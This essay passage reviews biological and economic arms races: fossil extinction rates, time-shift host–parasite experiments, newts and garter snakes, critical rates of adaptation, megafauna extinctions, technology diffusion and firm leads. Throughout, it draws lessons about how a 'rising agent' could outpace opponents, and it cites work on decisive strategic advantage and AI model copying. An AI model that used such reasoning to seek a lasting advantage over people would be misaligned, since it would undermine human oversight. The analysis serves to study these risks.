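Later tests gave mixed results. *Origins of Biodiversity* reports evidence that older genera in most cases face a lower risk of extinction, which is what Seth Finnegan and colleagues found for marine animals in 2008. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found no effect of age on fossil insects in the calmer periods before and after the mass extinction of about 252 million years ago. This result only weakly supports the law, because the estimates were 2.3 and 1.8 on a measure that equals 1 when age makes no difference, with ranges of uncertainty wide enough to include 1. During the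 mass extinction, older lineages were much more likely to die out. The same study notes that among planktonic foraminifera (single-celled sea creatures) and carnivorous mammals, younger groups were at greater risk.

Evidence that young groups die out more often would not refute the Red Queen explanation. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, says it is unclear whether this pattern is general, and gives several reasons why it could arise even if that explanation is correct. New species often occupy small areas, which makes them vulnerable. Fragile species also die young, so the old ones are disproportionately robust. For example, if half of all genera have a 20% chance of extinction per million years and the other half have a 5% chance, the average risk among survivors falls from 12.5% to about 7% in ten million years, although no genus has become safer.

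Even a perfectly constant extinction risk would not prove Van Valen's explanation, because random physical disasters could also produce one. Some palaeontologists hold that changes in climate, sea level and geology drive most extinctions, an idea that Anthony Barnosky named the Court Jester hypothesis. Indrė Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed a partial reconciliation in *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's hypothesis* (2017). Fossil groups typically spread, reach a peak and then decline. They concluded that competition and other interactions mainly affect when a group reaches its peak, while physical change mainly affects when it dies out. If so, rivals halt a rising lineage's expansion, but something else may drive it extinct much later.

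### Testing opponents from different times

Fossil lifespans cannot show whether two particular species are responding to each other, and present infection rates are little better. If 50% of hosts catch a parasite this year and 50% did a century ago, perhaps neither side has changed, or perhaps both have changed a great deal.

A time-shift test separates these possibilities by exposing one party to its opponent's past, present and future versions. The "future" opponents are those collected after the sample under test. Holding one side fixed shows how much the other has changed. Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015), in *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, explain that researchers can run the test when they can revive old organisms from frozen samples or from natural stores of seeds, eggs or spores.

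The pattern of results also shows which of two kinds of change is taking place. In escalation, each side keeps changing in one direction. For example, hosts become more resistant and parasites more infectious. In fluctuating selection, each side keeps changing type to counter the other's most common type, without lasting improvement. The invented figures below give the share of hosts that today's parasites infect.

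| Hosts tested | Escalation | Fluctuating selection |
|---|---|---|
| From the distant past | 90% | 50% |
| From the recent past | 65% | 70% |
| From the present | 50% | 50% |
| From the near future | 35% | 30% |

Under both escalation and fluctuating selection, parasites infect half of the hosts from their own time, so comparing only present-day pairs would not distinguish the two. Under escalation, the further back the hosts come from, the more easily today's parasites infect them. Under fluctuating selection, today's parasites do best against hosts from the recent past, to which they have just adapted, and lose that advantage against much older hosts.

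Buckling and Rainey (2002), in *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, used this approach in the laboratory. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a phage, repeatedly transferred samples to fresh nutrient broth, and tested phages from different transfers on the same bacteria. Compared with phages from the same transfer as the bacteria, phages from two transfers earlier infected fewer of them, and phages from two transfers later infected more. Over time, the phages evolved to infect a wider range of bacteria, and the bacteria evolved to resist a wider range of phages. Both sides therefore became more capable in absolute terms, but each cancelled part of the other's gain.

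Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues ran a similar test on a natural population in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007). The water flea *Daphnia* and its parasites both leave dormant stages in pond mud, and each layer preserves the generation alive when it settled. The researchers revived fleas and bacterial parasites from successive layers and exposed fleas from one layer to parasites from the same layer, an older one and a younger one. The parasites infected fleas from their own time more successfully than earlier or later fleas, and they had adapted within a few years. This fits fluctuating selection, since under escalation the youngest parasites would have done best against any given fleas.

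Their result also shows how a contest can get worse for one side while its odds of winning stay the same. According to National Geographic's *Mud time capsules show evolutionary arms race between host and parasite*, the bacteria became no better at infecting fleas over the period, but the infections became more severe. Each produced more spores, which fill the flea's body and effectively castrate it, and infected fleas had fewer and fewer offspring. By the usual measure, the share of contests won, the two sides had kept pace, even though each infection harmed the fleas more.

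A later field study found a pattern closer to escalation. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, collected leaves from eight horse chestnut trees in an Oxfordshire park from June to September. They took 96 bacterial samples from each tree's September leaves, 768 in all, and exposed each to 32 phage populations, one from each tree in each month. The bacteria were more resistant to phages from earlier months than to those from September. It made no difference how much earlier the phages were collected or whether they came from the same tree. To check whether the result was simply due to phages being scarcer early in the season, they also tested July and September bacteria against the same July phages, and the September bacteria were again more resistant.

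An earlier study of the same trees examined the phages instead and found that they were most infectious to recent bacteria from their own tree and less infectious to those from several months earlier. So the bacteria appeared to be accumulating general defences while the phages were adapting to particular local bacteria. The same contest can therefore look like escalation or fluctuation depending on which side researchers examine.

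### Why escalation often gives way to fluctuation

Råberg, Alacid and colleagues (2014) reviewed the existing time-shift tests in *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*. Bacteria and phages in the laboratory usually escalated, whereas water fleas and bacteria, snails and parasitic worms, and plants and rust fungi in the wild showed patterns consistent with fluctuating selection. The researchers concluded that fluctuation probably predominates in nature, at least over the periods tested. They added that laboratory experiments favour escalation because they tend to be short, use rich food and begin with genetically uniform populations.

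Part of the explanation is how each contest works. Brockhurst and colleagues describe escalation as depending on the difference between the two sides' traits, as when a weevil needs a long enough snout to drill through a fruit's skin. More of the trait is always better in the contest itself. Fluctuating selection arises when the parasite must match the host. Suppose 80% of hosts are type A and the rest are type B, and each type is vulnerable only to its own type of parasite. Parasites that infect A find a suitable host more often and multiply. Once they make up 90% of parasites, A hosts face nine times the danger that B hosts do. B hosts then become more common, and the advantage later passes to the parasites that infect B, although neither parasite is more capable than the other. In this kind of contest, a rising agent gains no lasting advantage by becoming better matched to its current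 opponents.

Brockhurst and colleagues also describe a "chase", in which the victim keeps evolving new forms and the exploiter follows. Lodgepole pines and the crossbills that eat their seeds seem to be an example, with cones and bills changing shape in response to each other. Unlike the hosts in the previous example, the victims do not return to old types, so an archive of old countermeasures would help the exploiter little.

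The same pair of species can also switch from escalation to fluctuation. In a longer experiment by Alex Hall and colleagues with the bacterium and phage that Buckling and Rainey used, resistance and infectivity first climbed, then levelled off while the types of bacteria and phage kept changing. Dennehy notes that some populations contained universally resistant bacteria and universally infectious phages, so evolution could produce them. They did not take over, apparently because such broad resistance and infectivity had come to reduce fitness too much. Poor conditions make that reduction larger. In soil, where bacteria have less food than in laboratory broth, the two species showed fluctuating selection from the start.

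A contest of this kind can stay balanced even with no limit on what could evolve, because each further gain takes resources from growth or reproduction. Eventually the next improvement is worth less than the growth or reproduction it would displace. But this restrains only a side that faces such a trade-off. If a rising agent needs few resources to add capability, or gets other benefits that make up for them, its opponents will be the first to reach the point where further improvement isn't worthwhile.

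### Supposed arms races

Many apparent arms races may not involve coevolution, and Dennehy stresses that two enemies surviving side by side is not evidence of it. In many early experiments, bacteria and phages lived together for long periods, with most of the bacteria resistant. He thinks it more likely that some susceptible bacteria survived in films on the vessel walls, where they sustained a small phage population that was not evolving in response to the resistance. When the microbiologists Stephanie Schrag and John Mittler prevented these films by repeatedly moving the culture to fresh vessels, the phages died out, which shows that the bacteria had outevolved them and that they had persisted only because of the films.

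Coevolution requires each side to adapt to the other more than once. Some experiments meet this standard. Dennehy cites a six-month study in which Marcia Marston and colleagues observed at least four rounds of adaptation and counter-adaptation between a marine bacterium and its phage. This is good evidence that phages can keep up in principle, but four rounds fall well short of an endless race.

A short record can make one kind of coevolution look like another. Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, warn that fluctuating selection may look like escalation to anyone who sees only the rising part of a cycle. The reverse mistake is also possible, since a contest can fluctuate for years and still drift slowly in one side's favour. Likewise, a few years of gains, or of none, may be too short a record to show whether a rising agent is gaining on its opponents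 in the long run.

A changing environment can also slow the race. In *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, researchers moved bacteria and phages between rich and poor broth at different rates. Rapid switching slowed the race because a useful mutation had less time to spread before conditions changed. An opponent in an environment that changes quickly may therefore adapt slowly even when it has the variation it needs.

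### An arms race between programs

A computer simulation avoids some of these problems, because researchers can keep every past competitor and replay any match. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game. The programs, called warriors, share the 8,000-cell memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to be the last one running. A warrior can kill an opponent by writing a fatal instruction where the opponent is about to execute one. It can also copy itself, or search the memory for enemies before attacking.

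Each run began with a single warrior written by a human. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, wrote and altered warriors, and a simulator scored them in battle. To stop the search from settling too early on one approach, the procedure kept the best warrior found for each of many types of behaviour. The winner of each round joined the list of opponents, and in the next round the model evolved a new warrior to do well against all the previous winners, which stayed unchanged.

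For comparison, the researchers first evolved warriors against fixed targets, with a separate search for each of 294 human-written programs. Of these programs, 96% lost to or tied with at least one of the evolved warriors, but a typical warrior was specialized to its own target and could defeat or tie with only 28% of them.

Successive rounds produced more versatile warriors. The team ran the procedure from 96 different starting programs and tested the winners one-on-one against 317 human-written programs they had not trained against. The average share of these programs that a winner could defeat or tie rose over the rounds, and one of the best warriors reached 85%. This share measures absolute capability because the human-written programs stayed the same.

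The warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, doing well and badly against the same human programs, although their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The convergence was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. Within each run, behaviour also changed less and less from round to round, but this is partly a result of the procedure, since each new winner is a smaller fraction of a growing list of opponents.

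The experiment is also relevant to whether coevolution escalates or fluctuates. The researchers counted cycles in which one warrior beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. There were 77% fewer of these cycles when each round took account of the last ten winners instead of only the latest. A population of parasites has no such record, and may lose its ability to infect old types of host while it adapts to new ones. Human defenders can keep records of old attacks and test every new defence against them, so they may accumulate general defences where a natural population would cycle.

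But only the newest warrior adapts in this game, so it omits the counter-adaptation that Red Queen dynamics require. In time-shift terms, each new warrior is tested only against past opponents, so its success does not show that anyone's relative advantage stays constant. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future versions could let many warriors evolve at once, which would come closer to real contests.

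The design also guarantees conditions that a real opponent might lack. The same language model produces every challenger by the same search procedure, a defeated side always gets another turn, and no warrior can use a victory to stop the next one from being written. Under these conditions, the experiment shows that a changing set of opponents can drive steady improvement and that retaining old opponents makes the improvement more general. It does not test whether the weaker side in an open contest would adapt quickly enough, because each battle starts only when the new challenger is ready.

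## How one side escapes an arms race

Some arms races in nature end with one side far ahead, and nothing makes the faster side wait for the slower one to adapt. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, described four possible endings. One lineage may drive the other to extinction. One may reach its best possible state and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point that neither can improve on by small changes, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Or the race may keep cycling without settling. In the first two, one side's capability has given it a lasting advantage over the other.

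### Unequal stakes

Dawkins and Krebs expected the side with more at stake to pull ahead. They called this the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that often loses the chase may still breed before it starves.

Sometimes the attacker has more to lose than the defender. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts are good at detecting the eggs but bad at detecting the chicks. Wadhawan (2013), in *101. Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle*, applies the principle to cuckoos, arguing that they must deceive their hosts to survive as a species, while the host species can survive losing some broods.

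The principle describes a single chase, but selection also depends on how often chases happen. Prey usually outnumber predators, so a particular rabbit may never meet a fox. Dawkins later called this the rare-enemy principle. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the two principles into one model. They measured selection by how much longer an animal would live, in proportion to its present lifespan, if the predator's success rate p shifted slightly in its favour. Their formulas simplify to:

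selection on prey = (share of prey deaths due to the predator) / p

selection on predators = (share of predator deaths due to hunger) / p

If foxes cause 5% of rabbit deaths and hunger causes 20% of fox deaths, selection on the foxes is four times as strong as on the rabbits, even though a rabbit dies every time it loses a chase. By the same reasoning, opponents who face many worse dangers than a rising agent are under little pressure to adapt to it, even if it destroys every one it attacks.

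In a second model, running speeds vary around an average in each species, and the faster animal wins the chase. Extra speed matters most when the two averages are equal. If predators lead by two standard deviations, they win 92% of chases, and a small gain in speed changes the odds only 37% as much as it would if the averages were equal. If they lead by four, they win 99.8% of chases, and the same gain has only 2% as much effect. Slightly faster prey are then almost always caught anyway, so the pressure on the losing side to improve fades as it falls further behind. The result resembles the discouragement effect among human rivals, except that no animal decides to give up.

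In these simulations, the race often settled at a constant gap between predators and prey. When prey greatly outnumbered predators, the predators could come to succeed in almost every attack. Prey never got that close to complete safety, because predators that rarely catch anything are under strong selection to improve. The model leaves out the drawbacks of being fast, which might have stopped either side earlier.

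### Newts and garter snakes

*Taricha* newts in western North America carry tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops nerves and muscles from working by blocking their sodium channels. The most toxic newts hold enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Some common garter snakes can eat them without lasting harm because the snakes' sodium channels have changed. In *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008) compared newt toxicity with snake resistance at 28 localities across more than 2,000 km, from British Columbia to southern California.

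To find out which side was ahead, the researchers had to express the newts' poison and the snakes' resistance in the same units. They measured the toxin in the skin of 383 newts. For the snakes, they used earlier tests in which 2,449 animals crawled along a track before and after an injection of the toxin. From these tests, they estimated how much toxin an average adult female snake at each locality would have to swallow to slow down by a given amount.

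If a swallowed newt's toxin slows a snake to below 15% of its normal speed, the snake is helpless or dead and the newt escapes. If the snake keeps more than 85% of its speed, it is unaffected and the newt dies. A little more toxin or resistance can change the outcome only between these limits, so the two species can exert selection on each other only in that range. Hanifin and colleagues called a locality mismatched if none of its newts would slow the average local snake to a speed within that range.

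More toxic newts generally lived alongside more resistant snakes, with a rank correlation of 0.71, which suggests a close race. But ten of the 28 localities were mismatched, and the snakes were ahead in all ten. The researchers found no locality where the newts were too poisonous for the local snakes. (They had as few as two newts from some places, so they could have missed a rare, very toxic one.)

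The snakes probably escaped at only four of the ten places. At the other six, the newts had little or no toxin, and the snakes were about as resistant as garter snake species that have mostly never coevolved with poisonous newts, so the race had probably never begun. At the four, all in California, moderately to highly toxic newts lived with the most resistant snakes known. Both species had apparently escalated until the snakes escaped. These snakes belong to two related groups, so the escape may have happened only once or twice.

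The snakes may have escaped through mutations of large effect. Much of the variation in resistance comes from a few changes to one sodium channel, and a single altered amino acid accounts for the extreme resistance of the snakes at Willow Creek. If snakes improve in small steps, each step leaves some newts toxic enough to survive an attack, and selection favours those newts. A mutation of large effect can carry the snakes past the 85% limit at once. After that, a newt with 10% more toxin dies like the others, so selection no longer favours extra toxin and the snakes keep their lead. The newts do not seem to have reached a physiological limit, since newts elsewhere, such as at Benton, Oregon, make extreme amounts of toxin.

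Nobody knows how long such a lead lasts. Resistant snakes crawl more slowly, so a population with more resistance than it needs might gradually become less resistant, and the race could start again. Hanifin and colleagues found no mismatched localities with intermediate levels of toxin and resistance, though we would expect some if this were common.

A later study casts doubt on how much the newts had evolved in response to the snakes. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey*, sampled 169 garter snakes and 138 newts at nine locations along 611 km of coast in Washington and Oregon. They also compared parts of the animals' DNA that selection probably does not affect, to see how closely related the populations are. If newt toxin had evolved mainly in response to the local snakes, the snakes' resistance should predict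 toxin levels better than the newts' ancestry does.

The snakes fitted this expectation but the newts did not. Local newt toxin explained about half the variation in snake resistance, and the snakes' ancestry added nothing significant. But the newts' population structure alone explained 82% of the variation in their toxin, and adding snake resistance did not improve the prediction. So the two species can appear closely matched because snakes adapt to newts, while the newts' toxin depends mostly on which other newts they breed with. Ancestry, latitude and climate change together along the coast, so their effects are hard to separate with nine sites. Hague and colleagues still think an arms race produced the most extreme levels of toxin and resistance, such as those in central Oregon.

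They suggest several reasons for the difference. A snake can become much more resistant through a few mutations, but making the toxin probably takes many genes, and interbreeding with less toxic neighbours would break up a useful combination of them. The newts may also need ingredients from their surroundings to make the toxin. And a snake that eats a deadly newt risks its life, whereas a predator usually risks only a meal while its prey risks death.

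None of the nine sites was fully mismatched, so the study did not retest the Californian escapes. But it makes them weaker evidence about what a determined opponent could do, because the snakes may have escaped from newts that were barely responding to them.

### A target that moves too fast

The Californian snakes probably escaped through one or a few large steps. A side can also escape by continuing to change faster than its opponent can follow. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch in 1995, calculated the rate of change beyond which an evolving population can't keep up. They modeled a changing environment, but the mathematics applies whenever the best response keeps moving in one direction.

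*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes a population in which the best value of some trait, such as coat thickness, moves by an amount k each generation. At first the population is well adapted and selection is weak, so it falls behind. The further behind it falls, the stronger selection becomes and the faster the population evolves. Eventually it evolves as fast as the best value moves and follows at a steady distance. Whether the population persists depends on how well its members survive and reproduce at that distance.

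The critical rate is the fastest the target can move without the population dying out. Suppose fitness follows a bell curve that peaks at the target, the trait's best value. Let G be the genetic variance of the trait, V the squared width of the bell curve plus the trait's total variance, and M the average number of surviving offspring per parent when the population is centred on the target. Each offspring counts as half for each of its two parents, so the population size is stable when the average per parent is 1.

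1. Selection closes a fraction G/V of the gap each generation, so to move by k, the population must trail by kV/G.
2. A gap of size L reduces the average number of surviving offspring to M × e^(−L²/2V).
3. This average falls to 1 when L = √(2V ln M), which is the largest gap the population can bear.

The critical rate is therefore

k_c = (G/V) × √(2V ln M)

In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) print the formula without the 2. The 2 follows from the bell curve, and omitting it would make the critical rate about 30% too low.

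If the trait's variance is 1, of which 0.3 is genetic, V is 10 and M is 1.9, the population closes 3% of the gap each generation and can tolerate a gap of about 3.6 standard deviations. Its critical rate is therefore about 0.11 standard deviations per generation.

| Movement per generation | Steady gap | Surviving offspring per parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.65 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 1.09 |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 0.54 |

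In the last row, the population would have to fall five standard deviations behind before it evolved fast enough to keep up, but at that distance its numbers would almost halve every generation. Kopp and Matuszewski stress that such populations usually die out because all their members, even the best adapted, are doing badly, rather than because they have run out of genetic variation. As numbers fall, variation disappears too, and extinction usually follows quickly.

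A tenfold increase in fertility, M, would only double the critical rate, to about 0.23. Doubling the genetic variance would have nearly the same effect. Weak selection can be more dangerous than strong selection. If selection were weaker, with V at 100 instead of 10, the critical rate would fall to about 0.03, because the population would have to be much further behind before selection moved it quickly enough. An opponent that a rising agent harms only slightly at first may likewise fall far behind before it adapts quickly enough.

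Real populations seem able to sustain only slow change. Pagel and colleagues simulated 120,000 populations, with characteristics drawn from ranges observed in nature, and moved the target they had to adapt to for up to 240,000 generations. The 5% that survived to the end had typically changed by about 3% of a standard deviation per generation, or about 2% after correcting for their unusually high supply of new mutations. Breeders have changed the number of bristles on fruit flies much faster, by about 20% of a standard deviation per generation for 75 generations or more. But they restored the population to full size after every round of selection, which nobody does for a wild species.

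Pagel and colleagues also warn that a species can change steadily while falling further behind its target, and then die out abruptly. Similarly, an observer who saw only that a rising agent's opponents were improving could wrongly conclude that they were keeping up.

A population can survive one sudden change in the target it is adapting to more easily than endless movement. If the target jumps and then stays put, the population may shrink at first but recover as it adapts, provided the jump was not too large and the population started large enough. If the target keeps moving, a population that has begun to shrink has no chance to catch up.

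A population can also keep up with a faster-moving target if its members adjust during their own lives. If individuals can make up 80% of each shift by changing their behaviour, inherited change has to supply only the other 20%. The population could then follow a target moving five times as fast, provided that adjusting did not reduce its members' survival or reproduction.

### The cognitive niche

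Humans rely on this kind of adjustment more than any other animal. In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", an idea the psychologist Steven Pinker developed in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Plants and animals defend themselves with inherited traits such as shells, poisons and speed, and can evolve a response to a new threat only over many generations. People reason about cause and effect, so they can invent a snare, a poisoned arrow or a way of cooking a toxic root within one lifetime, and use language to teach it to others.

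By Pagel and colleagues' figures, a large mammal that has a new generation every 25 years and can sustain change of 3% of a standard deviation per generation would change by about 1.2 standard deviations in a thousand years. Hunters could adopt dozens of new weapons and methods in that time.

Large animals broadly suffered most where skilled hunters arrived suddenly, as the theory implies. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, Africa, where humans evolved, lost about a fifth of its genera of large mammals, and Eurasia lost about a third. North America lost over 70%, and South America and Australia lost over 80%. African animals had lived with human ancestors for millions of years, and the hunting they had to adapt to improved slowly.

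The rival explanation is climate. Many of the American losses came near the end of the last ice age, when temperatures and vegetation changed quickly. Mammoths on St Paul Island, off Alaska, died out about 5,600 years ago, apparently when fresh water ran short and no people lived there. Using ancient DNA and other evidence, Eline Lorenzen and colleagues concluded in *Species-specific responses of Late Quaternary megafauna to climate and humans* (2011) that climate alone could explain the loss of the woolly rhinoceros, but that people probably contributed to the loss of Eurasia's steppe bison and wild horses. Researchers also dispute when people arrived in North America. If footprints in New Mexico are over 20,000 years old, as some believe, people and large animals shared the continent for thousands of years before most of the extinctions.

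Climate change alone doesn't easily explain these extinctions, because so many of the animals had survived earlier ice ages and the warm periods between them. It also doesn't easily explain why the ground sloths of the Caribbean islands outlived their mainland relatives by several thousand years and disappeared at about the time people arrived. People probably played a large part in most of the losses in Australia and the Americas, often together with a changing climate, but the balance must have differed between species.

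Even if hunters caused every extinction, that would not show that reasoning was their decisive advantage. The brown tree snake reached Guam by accident in the mid-twentieth century and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds without inventing new ways to hunt. Sudden arrival can be enough, because the prey face a fully developed predator before they have time to adapt. A predator that can reason can also surprise the same prey repeatedly by inventing new methods.

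The hunters also didn't need to be very effective. If a herd of 10,000 large animals can grow by at most 5% a year and people kill 7% of it each year, it shrinks by a little over 2% a year and is down to its last pair in about 360 years. That is only 14 generations at 25 years each, enough to evolve by about 0.4 standard deviations at the rate Pagel and colleagues found. An elephant-sized animal could therefore disappear without any one generation of hunters noticing much change.

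The calculation assumes that hunters keep killing the same share of the herd as it shrinks. Most specialised predators cannot do this, because their numbers fall when their prey becomes scarce. People could live on other food and still kill the last few large animals when they came across them. Their wide diet made them more dangerous to their prey, and it owed as much to cooking and general-purpose tools as to the speed of invention.

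Some victims can also learn within a lifetime. In *Recolonizing Carnivores and Naïve Prey* (2001), Joel Berger, Jon Swenson and Inga-Lill Persson studied moose whose ancestors had lived without wolves or bears for 50 to 130 years. The moose were very vulnerable when the predators returned. But in the Yellowstone region, mothers that lost calves to wolves became much more alert to wolf howls, and the moose adjusted within one generation. This is evidence against the idea that large animals died out simply because they never learned to fear people. Fear would have helped less against hunters who could drive a herd over a cliff or wait unseen at a waterhole.

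### Pathogens and pests that kept up

Many smaller organisms have kept pace with human invention. After doctors began to use penicillin widely in the 1940s, the share of *Staphylococcus* infections that resisted it at one London hospital rose from about one in seven in 1946 to more than half in 1948. Houseflies resistant to the insecticide DDT appeared within a few years of its widespread use. Rats evolved resistance to the poison warfarin less than a decade after it came into use around 1950.

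Bacteria have short generations and enormous populations. A bacterium that divides every half hour goes through about 17,500 generations a year, or 175,000 in the ten years it might take to develop a new antibiotic. As in the flask of bacteria and phages, a few resistant cells are often present before an antibiotic is used. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other species of bacteria, which then don't have to evolve the defence themselves.

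Rats breed much more slowly than bacteria, and there are far fewer of them. But like the snakes, they could become resistant to poison through single mutations of large effect, in a gene involved in blood clotting. Mammoths would have needed many changes in body and behaviour to become safe from people with spears, and they had few offspring in which a useful change could appear.

Humans lose their advantage in speed against organisms that breed fast enough, but they can still use reasoning to choose an attack that any member of the target population is unlikely to resist already. If one cell in 100 million resists each of two drugs, and the mutations are independent, only one in 10^16 resists both, so an infection of a billion cells would almost certainly contain none that do. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason, though resistance still evolves when patients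 receive only one effective drug or stop treatment early.

People eradicated smallpox in the 1970s without having to innovate faster than the virus evolved, even though it multiplied quickly. Vaccination was by then well over a century old. The vaccine trained the immune system to recognise many parts of the virus, so a single mutation did little to help it escape. The virus also had no animal host in which to survive, and vaccinators immunised the people around each outbreak until it had nobody left to infect.

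## How rivals copy and catch up

Human rivals can often acquire a capability without developing it themselves, as bacteria do when they pick up resistance genes from other species. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others by copying, purchase, leaks or theft. If it is fast enough, rivals soon have the results of research that the rising agent paid for.

### Why following can be cheaper than leading

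Just knowing that something works is valuable to a rival. Suppose a laboratory is considering ten ways to build a new machine, only one of which works, and each costs $100 million to try. On average, it will spend $550 million to find the one that works. A rival that learns which one worked spends only $100 million. Even if the rival learns only that the machine exists, it knows that the search is worth paying for.

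When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson argues in his essay for Forethought that the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek later built its R1 model by copying and improving on American companies' training techniques.

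A follower can also learn from what the leader sells. Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting a single phone, chip or robot to take apart. If the leader sells access to an AI model over the internet, a follower can send it many thousands of questions and train its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gets worked solutions that it would otherwise have had to buy from experts or find by trial and error, even though it never sees inside the leader's model.

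Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by banning the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to America with the designs in his memory and soon had a water-powered mill running in Rhode Island. Rivals can also steal knowledge when nobody will sell it, publish it or bring it to them by changing jobs.

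Imitating a product is usually cheaper than developing it, but the saving is often modest. In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues compared the cost of developing 48 new products with the cost of imitating them. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original work and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitation was no cheaper, which they attributed to know-how that the imitator lacked.

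### What slows copying

A leader's most obvious protection is secrecy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, pointed out that a secretive project can use its own discoveries as well as everything that others publish. Suppose a leader makes 10 discoveries a year and keeps them secret, while everyone else makes 90 and publishes them. The leader can use 100 and its rivals only 90. It can therefore pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which many people assume it would have to do. However, it can't sell anything that would reveal its discoveries.

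Some knowledge is hard to pass on even to people who are allowed to have it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and that none had succeeded from published descriptions alone. Such "tacit" knowledge also protects military secrets. In War on the Rocks, the military technology researchers Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

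A rival may also know how to copy the leader but lack the means. If a training run takes three months on 100,000 chips, a rival with the full method but only 10,000 chips needs two and a half years. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to make the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The United States and some of its allies restrict China's access to such machines and chips, which slows copying even if the method leaks.

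These obstacles can cause long delays. *The Global Diffusion of Ideas* cites work by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who found that countries differ greatly in how quickly they adopt frontier technologies. On average, countries adopted a technology about 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster. Comin and other colleagues found that diffusion also slows with distance.

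### Banks that made each other stronger

Rivals can keep up without copying if a stronger competitor pushes them to find their own improvements. *The Red Queen in organizational evolution* (Barnett and Hansen, 1996) describes how this can become a cycle. When a bank loses customers to a competitor, its managers look for ways to do better. If they succeed, the competitor starts losing customers, and its managers look for improvements too. Both banks could improve for decades without either becoming more profitable.

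Barnett and Hansen tested the idea on the failure rates of retail banks in Illinois, where thousands operated during the twentieth century. The state long restricted banks from opening branches, so most competed with a few others nearby. The researchers asked whether the competition a bank had faced in the past affected its chance of failing, and separated recent competition from competition long ago.

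Banks that had recently faced more competition were less likely to fail, but competition in the distant past made failure more likely. Barnett and Hansen attribute the harm from past competition to a "competency trap", in which an organisation keeps doing what worked against its old rivals after conditions have changed. A bank that learned to win farmers' deposits in the 1920s, for example, might have kept refining that skill when its town needed mortgages. Competing against many different generations of rivals could also hurt a bank, because each adjustment takes resources and what helps against one set of competitors may get in the way of dealing with the next.

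The banks that came through hard competition probably did learn from their rivals, but what they learned went out of date. If they had simply been stronger from the start, competition long ago should also have been a good sign, and it was a bad one. Opponents who have spent decades adapting to one another may therefore be well prepared for more of the same but badly prepared for a rising agent of a new kind.

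### How long leading firms stay ahead

Firms' leads over their rivals seem to have become shorter in the late twentieth century. In *Schumpeter's Ghost* (2005), Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli studied firms in a wide range of industries from the early 1970s to the late 1990s and found that periods of clearly superior financial performance became shorter, and not only in high technology. The firms that stayed on top increasingly relied on a series of short-lived advantages instead of a single lasting one.

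Yet the gap between leading firms and the rest has widened. In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal of the OECD compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with all the others. Between 2001 and 2013, the leaders' output per worker grew by roughly 3% a year and the other firms' by about 0.5%. At those rates, the leaders' output per worker rises by about a third relative to the other firms' in twelve years. The gap widened more in industries where governments had done less to open markets to competition, so technology was probably not the only cause.

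The findings are compatible because they concern different decades and different measures, and the OECD group reselected the top 5% each year. A few leaders can keep overtaking one another while all of them pull further ahead of the rest. A few close competitors may therefore be enough to stop a rising agent from staying ahead for long, but most of the world could still fall further behind whichever of them is leading.

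### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that latecomers have largely lost the "advantage of backwardness" in advanced weapons. Scholars of international relations have often assumed that latecomers have this advantage because they can use the leader's research without paying for it.

Gilli and Gilli compared two attempts to catch up. Britain's *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, and within three years Germany had a comparable ship in service. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22, and they judged that China was still struggling to match American jets despite reverse engineering and cyber espionage. They think the growing complexity of weapons has fully offset the help that globalisation and better communications give imitators.

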